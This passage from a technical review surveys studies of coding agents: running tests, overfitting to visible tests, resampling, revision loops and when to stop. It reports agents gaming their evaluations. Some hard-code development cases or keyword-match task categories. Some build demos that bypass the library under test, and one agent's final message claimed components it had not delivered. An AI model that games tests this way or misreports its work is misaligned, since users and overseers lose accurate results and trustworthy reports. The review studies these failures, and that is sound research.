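A resolve rate also doesn't measure how much damage a failed patch does. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) measured this as the share of pass-to-pass tests that an agent's patches break. They ran a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B on the first 100 tasks of Verified with three prompts. The first was a plain prompt, and the second added instructions for test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code that has to pass it. The third kept that approach and added short directions and a map from source files to the tests that might be affected. A program builds the map beforehand by tracing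 which tests import or call which code. The agent then looks up the files it has changed and runs the tests listed for them.

| | Plain prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first with a map of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of tests broken (%) | 6.08 | 9.94 | 1.82 |

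Alonso and colleagues conclude that telling a small model how to test does harm, and that it needs to know which tests to run. The share of broken tests supports this, but nearly the same number of patches broke something under all three prompts. The large differences come from a few patches that broke many tests. With the test-first prompt, four tasks account for 683 of the 799 broken tests. The agent broke 407 fewer tests with the map than with the plain prompt, and two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of that difference. On one of these, the agent with the map broke 12 tests instead of 322. On the other, it submitted no patch, which counts as breaking no tests.

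Severe failures were rarer with the map in one run of 100 tasks, but Alonso and colleagues report no significance tests. A second experiment, with another small model and only 25 tasks, found no regressions with or without the map. With the map, the number of tasks resolved rose from six to eight, with four gained and two lost.

Running only the relevant tests is a sensible way to save effort in a large project. According to *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse*, agents working in Codex's own code repository have standing instructions to run the tests for the component they changed, and to run the complete suite only after changing shared code.

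### Developers' tests left in the repository

The clearest evidence that visible tests help agents in repositories comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). BOBA turns the commit histories of 140 Python projects into chains of 20 requests, each asking for a change the developers really made. Hidden tests score every request. One experiment starts the agent after all the earlier requests have been completed correctly, either by the agent or by the developers, and measures how often the agent completes the next one.

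Cuadron and Gupta ran this experiment twice, once with the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository, where the agent could read and run them, and once without those tests. The tests for the new request, which determined the agent's score, were hidden both times. The visible tests raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether the models were building on their own code or the developers'. Without the visible tests, the two models succeeded on roughly 93 to 95% of requests, so adding them eliminated more than half of the failures.

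Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the gain. The agent could use the earlier tests to detect when a change broke existing behaviour, which was the most common cause of the failures they examined in the full chains for all but one of the ten models. The tests also revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the hidden tests for the next request relied on. An agent can learn a name by reading a test file without running it, so the experiment measures the value of having the tests, and an unknown part of that value comes from running them.

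The experiment also included GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but technical differences between each model's two runs made it impossible to isolate the effect of the tests. GLM-5.2 did 4 to 5 points worse with the tests visible, but Cuadron and Gupta do not interpret this drop because a proxy, a server that relays the model's requests, malfunctioned during that run. The positive result therefore rests on the other two models.

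The developers' tests contained information that the models could not reliably supply. Cuadron and Gupta also had models write test suites from a specification alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. That code passed 55.9% of the suites by Fable 5 and 30.1% of those by GPT-5.6. Bad suites can lower the resolve rate. The untrained model's tests did so in ExecCritic, while better tests raised it.

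This also helps explain the small effects in the other two studies. Running a repository's existing tests or tests the agent wrote can catch a mistake or a regression but rarely reveals a requirement the agent has missed.

### How far the null results reach

The samples are too small to rule out a useful benefit. In Lin and colleagues' four comparisons of free and forbidden execution for commercial agents, the two settings gave different results on 37 tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the benefit of free execution runs from about −2 to +4 points. The upper end is about the size of the gain in the BOBA experiment. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two settings were equivalent to within five points, and only Codex on Verified met that standard. Their study and the one by Alonso and colleagues both used the first 100 tasks in the benchmark's order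 instead of a random sample.

The fixes are also short. According to Cuadron and Gupta, the median fix in Verified changes seven lines in one file, compared with 94 lines in four files on SWE-Bench Pro and 73 lines in three files for a BOBA request. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) cites an audit by Ganhotra that also found that most Verified tasks involve a single file. A strong model can often get a seven-line fix right by reading the code.

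Lin and colleagues looked for a larger benefit from execution on longer fixes and did not find one. On the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix had at least four separate edits, Claude Code resolved six without execution (46.2%) and three with it (23.1%). They suggest that test output may disrupt the reasoning a scattered fix requires, but establishing this would take far more long tasks. None of these experiments resembles building a whole application, such as the one in *Building to the Test* (2026), which is scored with 222 browser tests.

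Memorization could also make running code look less useful than it is, because a model that remembers a fix has little to learn from a failing test. OpenAI found memorization of some Verified tasks in every frontier model it tested. Lin and colleagues tested for this by comparing the patches an agent wrote with and without execution. Only 24% of the pairs were identical for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which they take as evidence against recitation. But a model can remember which function to change, and roughly how, and still write the patch differently each time.

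Their second check used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This check is also inconclusive, because the fixes were on GitHub before the original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and could have been in the model's training data. The model also resolved only 6 to 14% of tasks, whether execution was free or forbidden, which left little room for a difference to appear.

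The projects in BOBA are much less famous than those in SWE-bench. The median one has 46 GitHub stars and 424 lines of code. Three Claude models could still reproduce 14 to 19% of sampled changes from these projects almost word for word. They did no measurably better on the projects they remembered, although the uncertainty of 12 to 18 points could hide a real effect. Small projects may also make visible tests look more useful than they would be in a codebase like Django's, where an agent has to pick the few relevant tests out of thousands.

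The studies also used different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are older than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which gained from the developers' tests, and no study has banned execution for the newer pair. The small models in *TDAD* and in the OpenCode runs had short context windows, so their difficulties with long instructions and test output may not carry over to other models. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to SWE-bench-style bug fixing and expect execution to be useful for tasks such as making a program faster, where an agent has to time the code.

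## Overfitting to visible tests

In Lin and colleagues' repository experiments, most patches that failed the official tests had passed the agent's own checks. Researchers encountered the same problem years before language models wrote patches, in automated program repair, where a search program edits faulty code until it passes a test suite.

### Passing patches in 2015

GenProg, one of the best-known repair systems of that period, uses no language model. It takes a faulty C program and a test suite with at least one failing test, and looks for statements that run mostly in the failing tests. It then deletes code there or copies statements from elsewhere in the same program, and runs the tests on each variant. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

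Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked those patches and those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removed the bug.

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
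|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The drop from reported to plausible patches came from faulty checking. Some acceptance tests checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it printed. The drop from plausible to correct patches came from overfitting. For 16 of the 18 bugs on which GenProg produced a plausible patch, the patch passed the tests but left the bug in place or broke the program in some other way.

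Most of these patches removed behaviour. Of 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as dropping a block of code or returning early from a function. A deletion passes if the faulty code caused the failure and no other test needs that code. Some of the patches also introduced new buffer overflows, a common security vulnerability. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which only removes functionality, and it performed at least as well as the three more elaborate systems.

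They then added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches. The new tests stopped the wrong patches, but GenProg had few correct ones to find. A later system's search covered correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those were within GenProg's reach. Because tests can only reject programs, their value depends on how often the system generates a correct one.

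Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting in the same year with separate visible and hidden tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course, including one that finds the median of three numbers. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment and the other mostly generated by a tool to cover every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) one suite to repair against and scored the patches with the other.

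Patches often passed the test suite used for repair but failed tests in the other suite. On programs that already passed most tests, the repair tools were as likely to break behaviour as to fix it. The instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated tests. Removing unnecessary edits from a patch did not help.

The students also overfitted. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, but learned only how many tests had passed. Neither tool overfitted significantly less than the students did, so overfitting does not require automated repair or visible test code.

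### What a passing test is worth

Some overfitting follows from selection alone, even if nobody tries to satisfy the tests. Let q be the share of candidate programs that are correct, and f the share of wrong programs that pass the visible tests anyway. If every correct program passes, then out of all candidates a share q is correct and passes, and a share (1 − q)f is wrong and passes. The probability that a passing program is correct is therefore

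P(correct | pass) = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

With f = 0.02, the tests catch 98% of wrong programs. For 1,000 candidates, this gives the following.

| q | Correct programs, all passing | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 990 | about 20 | 34% |

The overfitting rate is 15% in the first row and 66% in the second, although the tests are the same. Nearly the same number of wrong programs pass in both rows, but only a tenth as many correct ones do in the second, so a pass is much weaker evidence on a hard task than on an easy one. For a pass to be 90% reliable at q = 0.01, only about one wrong program in 900 could pass the tests.

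Real tests can be far weaker than tests with f = 0.02. In Jha's experiments, 212 of 488 wrong first programs passed every public test, so f was 0.43. At q = 0.1, a program that passed such tests would be correct about one time in five.

Agent-written tests make a pass less reliable because they also reject correct programs. If only a share s of the correct programs pass, the probability that a passing program is correct becomes sq / (sq + (1 − q)f). With q = 0.1 and f = 0.02, tests that reject half of the correct programs reduce this probability from 85% to 74%.

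### Sampling until a program passes

Extra attempts do not change this probability. If a scaffold samples blindly on one task until a program passes, and q and f stay the same, the program it submits is correct with probability q / (q + (1 − q)f). In the first row of the table, the model would be right only 85% of the time however many attempts it makes, so a stronger model that solves 90% of such tasks in one attempt would do better.

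Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from models in the Llama, Command and GPT families. They used the original tests as the visible ones and checked the programs that passed against the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They estimated that, even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models would be right less often than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

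Weaker models also had higher overfitting rates, in a nearly linear relationship. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and write more fragile programs. However, the formula predicts the same pattern even if wrong programs pass equally often for every model, because a weaker model has a lower q. The study's measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

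Most of the errors that the original tests missed were ordinary. One program that should have kept the positive numbers in a list also converted them to integers, which the tests didn't catch because they contained only integers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third used a loop that was too slow for large inputs. The larger suites also have faults. In one problem, they reject programs that raise an error on an empty list, although the task description doesn't make clear what should happen.

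Across a benchmark, the overfitting rate rises with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent, because the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are the hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks with q = 0.5 and 50 hard ones with q = 0.01, and f = 0.02 for all of them. The table gives the expected number of tasks. The last column is a score, with one point added for each correct program submitted and four subtracted for each wrong one.

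| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a passing program | Correct | Wrong | Overfitting rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 1.5 | 5.5% | 19.5 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 3.7 | 7.7% | 29.7 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 62.1 | 26.9 | 30.2% | −45.4 |
| No limit | 100 | 65.8 | 34.2 | 34.2% | −71.0 |

The number of correct programs keeps growing with more attempts, so continued sampling looks worthwhile if wrong submissions aren't penalized. With the penalty, three attempts is best in this example, and later attempts mostly add wrong programs on hard tasks.

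Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on their HumanEval samples, with penalties for a wrong program from zero to eight times the value of a correct one. At four times that value, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. At high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts, because even the first was too likely to produce a wrong program. The right penalty depends on the use. A bug in security code may do harm that far outweighs the value of a correct function, while a developer who reads every line before accepting it loses only some time on a wrong program.

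These results have limits. The overfitting rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no explanation. Most of the effect came from the subset of problems with the poorest tests. The visible tests were written by people and rejected no correct programs, which is more favorable than what an agent gets from its own tests. Every program was a fresh sample, generated without feedback from earlier attempts.

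### Why revision lets more wrong programs through

Under blind resampling, a wrong program passes only if its error happens not to affect its results on the visible inputs. With feedback, the model knows an input on which it failed, and often the expected value, and it edits the program until that input works. Some edits fix the underlying fault, but others fix only the result for that input, which raises f.

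The median task shows how a model can overfit without intending to cheat. Returning the last element of the list instead of the middle one gives 2 for `[3, 1, 2]` and 5 for `[5]`, so it passes both visible tests. A model that guesses the rule from the failed example may well try it. Each further round gives the model another chance to find an edit that fits only those two inputs. Special-casing is the extreme form, since a program with an exception for every visible input passes all the visible tests and f reaches 1.

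Feedback can also raise q, because an error message sometimes leads the model to the real fault. Whether a pass becomes more reliable depends on whether q or f grows faster. Suppose revision doubles q from 0.1 to 0.2 but raises f from 0.02 to 0.1. A passing program is then correct with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%, down from 85%, even though the loop produces twice as many correct programs.

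Selection adds to this. A program is revised only if it fails, so the tasks in a revision loop are harder on average than the whole set, and q starts lower for them.

### Revision against generated tests on SWE-bench

Ahmed and colleagues' data show the combined result on real repositories. They took patches and tests generated from issue text and revised the patches that failed those tests (see the first section). GPT-4o's results were similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

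| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting rate before revision | 21.8% (50 of 229) | 33.0% (58 of 176) |
| Patches that passed the generated test only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, patches that failed the hidden tests | 14 | 13 |
| Overfitting rate after revision | 25.5% (64 of 251) | 35.9% (71 of 198) |

Claude's patches were correct 78% of the time when they passed the generated test at once, and 36% of the time when they passed only after revision. For GPT-4o, the figures were 67% and 41%. The drop is consistent with both a lower q among the remaining tasks and a higher f caused by the feedback. The study did not include blind resampling on the same 220 failed patches, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Claude's net gain was only five tasks out of 449.

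The loop itself may have contributed. In each iteration, a language model acting as a critic saw the results of the test on the old and new code and chose whether to change the code or the test. When an edit still left the test failing on the new code, the scaffold decided whether to keep it with the score

reward = ⅓ (test fails on old code) + ⅓ (test passes on new code) + ⅓ coverage

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and coverage is the share of changed lines that the test executes. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the coverage term may push a patch towards the path the test happens to take. The models also tended to treat the tests as correct. Of Claude's 22 successful revisions, 18 changed only the code, three changed only the test, and one changed both.

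The Django example from the first section shows that a revised patch can miss behavior the generated test does not check. The revised patch called Python's `json.dumps`, which writes a value in JSON notation, and caught the error raised when a value has no JSON form, such as a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings. The model had therefore anticipated such values, but the generated test used only `{"foo": "bar"}` and gave no indication of what the page should display for them. The model chose the placeholder for an empty field, but the hidden test required Python's notation.

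Overfitting persisted when the loop hid the generated test from the model. Better tests reduced it much more than hiding the test did. Ahmed and colleagues reran the loop with oracle feedback, using the official tests for each issue as the visible tests. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's (13 of 223) and 11.3% of GPT-4o's (22 of 194) still failed because they fixed the reported bug but broke something else that the repository's existing tests check.

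The gain in solved tasks is harder to establish. The paper reports that Claude's total rose from 229 to 243, about three percentage points, but its table lists only 210 resolved tasks in this condition. Whichever total is right, correct tests for the reported bug don't protect old behaviour unless the agent can also identify the existing tests that its patch must keep passing.

### Development cases and held-out cases in AgentSWE

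The evidence so far concerns older models and small pieces of code. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested recent models on the much larger job of building or improving an agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or repairs repositories. The coding agent gets a written requirement and a few development cases. It can submit a snapshot of its work at any time, and the scaffold runs it on those cases and returns scores and a summary of the problems. When the work ends, the benchmark freezes the result and runs it on held-out cases, scoring it from 0 to 100.

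The benchmark has ten Creation tasks (starting from scratch), ten Editing tasks (adding features to an existing agent), and five Optimization tasks (raising a working agent's score on a known benchmark). Each Creation and Editing task has two development cases and six held-out ones.

Eleven Creation runs finished development with scores of at least 90 but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had hard-coded its two development cases. An Editing run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the development cases and 28.3 on the held-out cases. In repeated builds of a database agent, GPT-5.6 Sol twice reached 99 in development, then scored 11.0 and 6.5 on the held-out cases.

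These gaps overstate the amount of special-casing. Wang and colleagues designed the Creation and Editing held-out cases to cover parts of the requirement that the development cases leave out, so an honest but incomplete agent also loses points. Many Creation agents did not work properly. Of the 270 held-out executions that the researchers traced, 157 failed basic validity checks, mostly by crashing or running out of time. Language models graded the output in both families, which is less exact than running tests.

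The Optimization tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because the development and held-out cases come from the same pool and both use the original benchmark's scoring. The agents gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Part of this difference would appear even without any fitting, since the scaffold keeps the snapshot with the highest development score, and that score is likely to be inflated by chance.

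But many agents did fit their code to the visible cases. Wang and colleagues, who used AI agents for the first round of labelling, found code written for the visible cases in 14 of the 25 Optimization runs and in 13 of the 33 Editing runs that delivered anything. On PinchBench, a benchmark for personal-assistant agents, two DeepSeek models wrote rules that recognised the visible task categories by keyword and applied separate instructions to each. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the development cases but fell by about 15 points each on the held-out cases.

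Removing the development cases did not help. In a small experiment with three runs per condition, a coding agent with no development cases scored 0.0 on PDF translation and 4.2 on making slide presentations. With two cases it scored 34.3 and 33.5, and with four it scored 33.2 and 15.2, though the PDF scores varied too widely between runs to support much of a comparison between two cases and four. The agent learned from the first cases how the program would be run and what it had to deliver. These cases raised q a great deal, but the agent could also fit its program to them.

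Agents also did not always fix the faults that feedback described. In eight of the ten Editing runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the development feedback identified a requirement that the agent had violated, but the finished product still violated it on the held-out cases.

### Programs inferred from examples alone

Overfitting should be easiest when the model has only examples to work from. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian et al., 2026) studies this setting with DIO-Agent, a system that receives eight input-output pairs and no description, and has to find the program that produced them. The program it finds is then scored on fifteen hidden pairs.

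For example, the outputs for 4, 6 and 12 might be `[2, 2]`, `[2, 3]` and `[2, 2, 3]`. The rule is to list the prime factors. A lookup table with one line per example also produces all three outputs, but it fails on 9.

In each round of DIO-Agent, a language model edits the current program, the scaffold runs it, and the failed examples go into later prompts. The examples come in stages, from simple to complex. The instructions forbid lookup tables and tell the model that unseen inputs will decide the score. The selection score penalizes complexity and copying examples into the code.

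Despite these precautions, 42 of 115 runs failed the hidden examples, and 36 of those 42 had a perfect score on the visible ones. The other 73 runs passed both sets, so the overfitting rate was 33% (36 of the 109 runs that were perfect on the visible examples). The overfitted programs averaged 834 characters, while the successful ones averaged 250.

Dong and colleagues also followed each program's complexity from stage to stage.

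| Change in complexity as examples arrived | Runs | Passed the hidden examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shrank throughout | 18 | 17 (94.4%) |
| Stayed about the same | 37 | 31 (83.8%) |
| Grew, then shrank | 18 | 12 (66.7%) |
| Grew throughout | 34 | 9 (26.5%) |
| Other patterns | 8 | 4 (50.0%) |

If a program grows with every new batch of examples, the model probably has not found the rule and is adding a branch for another special case after each round of feedback.

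Task difficulty could also explain the pattern, because harder tasks need longer programs and have lower success rates. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated each task's difficulty from other methods' results and repeated the analysis on a larger set of runs. Programs that kept growing succeeded 24.2% of the time, about 23 percentage points below the rate predicted from task difficulty. Programs that kept shrinking succeeded 90.8% of the time, about 21 points above the predicted rate. The trend remained after accounting for difficulty, but this check did not cover the comparison of program lengths.

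### Coverage and program length as warning signs

An agent cannot calculate its own overfitting rate without the hidden tests, but it can measure how much of its code the visible tests execute and how long the program has become.

Low test coverage was associated with overfitting in both program repair and SWE-bench. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, test suites that covered less of the program led to patches that generalised less well. Ahmed and colleagues measured the share of changed lines that the generated test ran. Among Claude's patches that passed the generated test, the median share was 1 for correct patches and below 0.8 for overfitted ones. The means were much closer, at 0.95 for correct patches and 0.9 for overfitted ones, so many overfitted patches also had high coverage.

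Coverage is most useful for finding code that no test has run. In the Django patch, the mistake was the line that returned the placeholder, which the generated test never ran. Coverage does not expose special-casing. In the median program from the first section, the test on `[3, 1, 2]` runs the special case and the test on `[5]` runs the last line, so the two tests cover every line of a program that is wrong on most inputs. Dong and colleagues likewise report that their visible examples gave full coverage of each task, yet a third of the programs that passed them were still wrong.

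Program length can reveal overfitting that coverage misses, because exceptions for individual inputs make the program longer. Steady growth would have been a useful warning sign in Dong and colleagues' 115 runs, flagging 25 of the 42 failures and wrongly flagging 9 of the 73 successes. But length failed completely as a signal on geometry problems, where overfitted programs averaged 247 characters, about the same as successful programs overall. Overfitted arithmetic programs averaged 1,092.

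Neither sign would have revealed the error in the program that finds the median by sorting. It has two lines, and the visible tests run both, but it is wrong for every even-length list whose two middle numbers differ. A short program can implement the wrong rule even when tests run every line, and only another test or a closer reading of the task will reveal the mistake.

Poor style may be a third sign. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow conventions for naming, comments and length. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these conventions less often than programs that also passed the larger suites. This held for every model and convention they tested.

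Two of these systems used such signs to choose between programs. Ahmed and colleagues included coverage in their loop's reward, but left its use as an early warning of overfitting to future work. DIO-Agent penalised complexity and copied examples when choosing which program to keep, but its programs still grew throughout 34 of the 115 runs. During the search, it also encouraged simpler programs by asking its model to try constants before conditions and conditions before loops. Without that instruction, the average success rate fell from 58.6% to 53.8%. An agent under pressure to keep its code short and covered by tests could learn to satisfy those measures while still overfitting, for instance by packing its special cases into one dense line that every test executes.

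## When to stop revising

Most of the scaffolds described so far stop revising when the visible tests pass or the agent runs out of rounds, while repository agents such as Claude Code usually decide for themselves when to submit. A revision loop can stop too early, because a program that passes the tests may still be wrong or may not be what the user asked for. It can also go on too long, which uses extra time and tokens and may lead the agent to break a program that was already correct.

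### A library tested through a demo

In *Building to the Test*, agents stopped at a perfect score without delivering what the task requested. Researchers at Microsoft had them rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, the company's collection of interface components, using the web framework Angular instead of the original's React. The agents could read the original code, about 5,800 lines, as the specification. They were told to build a component library that developers could import into their own applications, and not to deliver a demo instead.

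The score was how many of 222 browser tests passed. These tests click on a table, press keys and check what appears on the page. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demo application that displays the components, and an agent had to build that demo too before it could run the tests.

GitHub's Copilot CLI did the task nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For each model, the agent had no access to the tests in three runs. In the other six, it had oracle feedback, meaning it could run the tests at any time and see each test's name and whether it passed. In three of those six runs, the prompt described the tests as a development aid and "not as the goal". In the other three, the prompt omitted this warning and told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

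The researchers also audited the code for the four parts of the table that must keep state: row selection, sort order, column widths and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the demo called the library or did the work itself. The agents without tests had built no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each of those agents' libraries.

| Model and condition | Tests passed in the three runs (of 222) | Parts where the demo bypassed the library (of 4) |
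|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude, tests with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT-5.5, tests with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, – |
| GPT-5.5, tests without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests, which call individual functions but don't run the table in a browser. In one run, the agent considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests were enough.

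Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. The audit found 20 such cases in all. In 12, the library contained code for the part but the demo never called it, and in the other eight, the library had no working code for the part. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though the agent's final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among its reusable components.

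To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced the library's code for a part with a function that does nothing and reran that part's tests, which should fail if the demo depends on the library. In one Claude run whose demo used the library for column widths, the number of resizing tests passed fell from 29 to 17. In a GPT-5.5 run whose demo had its own copy of the code, all 29 still passed. Results stayed the same in all 12 cases of unused library code, while the three parts used as controls each passed 7 to 15 fewer tests.

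Claude's demos used the library throughout in four of six runs, whereas GPT-5.5's bypassed it in all five runs in which the agent used the tests. In the other two Claude runs, the prompt didn't include the warning. But three runs per prompt are too few to show that the warning made the difference, and GPT-5.5's demos bypassed the library even with it.

The exception among the GPT-5.5 runs scored 161, within the range of the runs without tests. The agent opened the test tool's help page, never ran the tests, and finished in about nine minutes. It delivered a library without a demo, which the researchers later scored with their own demo. They conclude that using the tests, not just having them, leads to the bypassed libraries. However, an agent that builds no demo has nowhere to put a second copy of the code, so this run could not have shown the fault.

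### More behaviour, less library

The tests greatly improved what a person sees in the browser. Runs without them passed 170 tests on average. The feedback contained only test names and verdicts, so the agents had to work out each fix from the original code. Some of the gain may come from extra work. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on the task without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the suite between 35 and 114 times. No condition made agents without tests work that long, though they stopped by choice.

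Many of the high-scoring submissions were worse when judged by the request. A developer who imported the library from one of the eight missing cases would have had to write the selection or sorting code again. The 12 cases of unused code are harder to judge because the code may work, but the tests never ran it and the researchers did not connect it to a demo of their own. For the runs without tests, the researchers wrote the demos to call the library, so those runs could not have shown a bypassed library. The table therefore leaves them blank, although *Building to the Test* counts them as clean.

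The agents also dropped other work that the tests did not measure. Without the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 unit-test files per run and included the file needed to publish the library as a package. In the six runs with the tests, it did neither, even when its library was complete.

### Submitting the same wrong patch five times

Without a reliable test, an agent's decision to submit may be weak evidence that it has solved the task. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) used mini-SWE-agent to run four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times per task.

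| Model | Runs that submitted a patch (%) | Runs that resolved the task (%) | Tasks with five submissions and no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 65 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 50 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 44 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99 | 18 | 33 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures. They account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. In one example, astropy's table class silently converted a certain kind of array to another type, and the correct fix removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it.

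Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a patch is right. Mehta finds that the five wrong patches for a task resemble one another far more than they resemble patches for other tasks, and infers that the model misreads the issue the same way each time. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two patches for the same task are likely to touch the same code. But the results also suggest that errors repeat across runs, since on most tasks a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five.

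Telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before its first edit did not help much in Mehta's experiment. The resolve rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, the average run grew from 10.5 steps to 17.2, and silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, a wrong patch can pass the agent's own tests.

Gemini submitted less often, but not always because it detected that its attempt had failed. On a matplotlib task, it used all 250 steps in each of its five runs, rereading the same files without making an edit.

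### Editing a program that is already correct

Mehta tested whether agents notice when there is nothing to fix by applying the developers' fix to ten tasks beforehand and giving the agents the original bug reports. Each of the four models still submitted a change in 60% to 90% of its runs. GPT-5 submitted an empty patch in 40% of its runs, more often than the others. Mehta counted any change as a mistake, so the results don't show how often the changes broke something. The bug reports also gave the agents a reason to expect a bug.

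Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured the damage from repeated revision. They gave a model 800 C++ programs submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not, and asked it to find and fix any bugs. They then fed each new version back to the model for up to 100 rounds. The repair rate is the chance that a round corrects a wrong program, and the damage rate is the chance that a round breaks a correct one. The table gives both rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature 0.

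| How the model edits | Program at the start | Repair rate per round (%) | Damage rate per round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one passage | Correct | 6.2 | 29.3 |
| Replaces one passage | Wrong | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| Rewrites the file | Correct | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Rewrites the file | Wrong | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Revision was more likely to damage the code than to repair it in three of the four rows. Some runs never settled on a solution. In one, the model changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, changed it back in the next round, and kept alternating between the two.

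These conditions were unusually hard. The model saw only the program, not the problem statement, test results or earlier versions, so it had to guess what the program was for. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also small. The results show how a loop behaves without outside evidence that a program is wrong.

Whether another round helps also depends on how many programs are already correct. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, derive the condition. Let q be the share of programs that are correct now, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. One more round changes the share of correct programs by

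(1 − q)α − qβ

which is negative when

q > α / (α + β)

In the first row of the table, α = 0.062 and β = 0.293, so another round does harm on average once more than 17% of the programs are correct. In the last row, the threshold is 58%.

Test results help because they let the scaffold revise only the programs that fail. If the visible tests are correct, every program that fails them is wrong, so q is 0 among the programs in the loop and revision cannot reduce the number of correct ones. Agent-written tests can be wrong, so correct programs can fail them and enter the loop. In Reflexion's loop on MBPP, q was 0.59, so revision would have helped only if α was more than 1.44 times β.

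A model can also break correct code when the test results are accurate but it must keep editing. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 30 faulty HumanEval programs and required three revisions of each, even if an earlier revision passed. When the model received detailed, current test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. The model produced a correct program at some point in 85.3% of runs, but in 16.0% of all runs it then broke the program and ended with an incorrect one.

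Allowing the model to leave the code alone probably reduces this loss. In a second experiment, the prompt let the model return a program unchanged, and it broke a correct one in only 5 of 135 attempts. All five failures were on a single problem, where the model reported that it was done and supplied no code. A scaffold that kept the existing program in such cases would have prevented them.

Outdated test results were more harmful. When the scaffold showed the model a failure report from an earlier, faulty version of the program, the model broke 12 of 135 correct programs, and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen broke 34. In one task, a cipher was supposed to shift letters by 4 places. The old report came from a version that shifted them by 12, and the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

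### How many rounds are worth running

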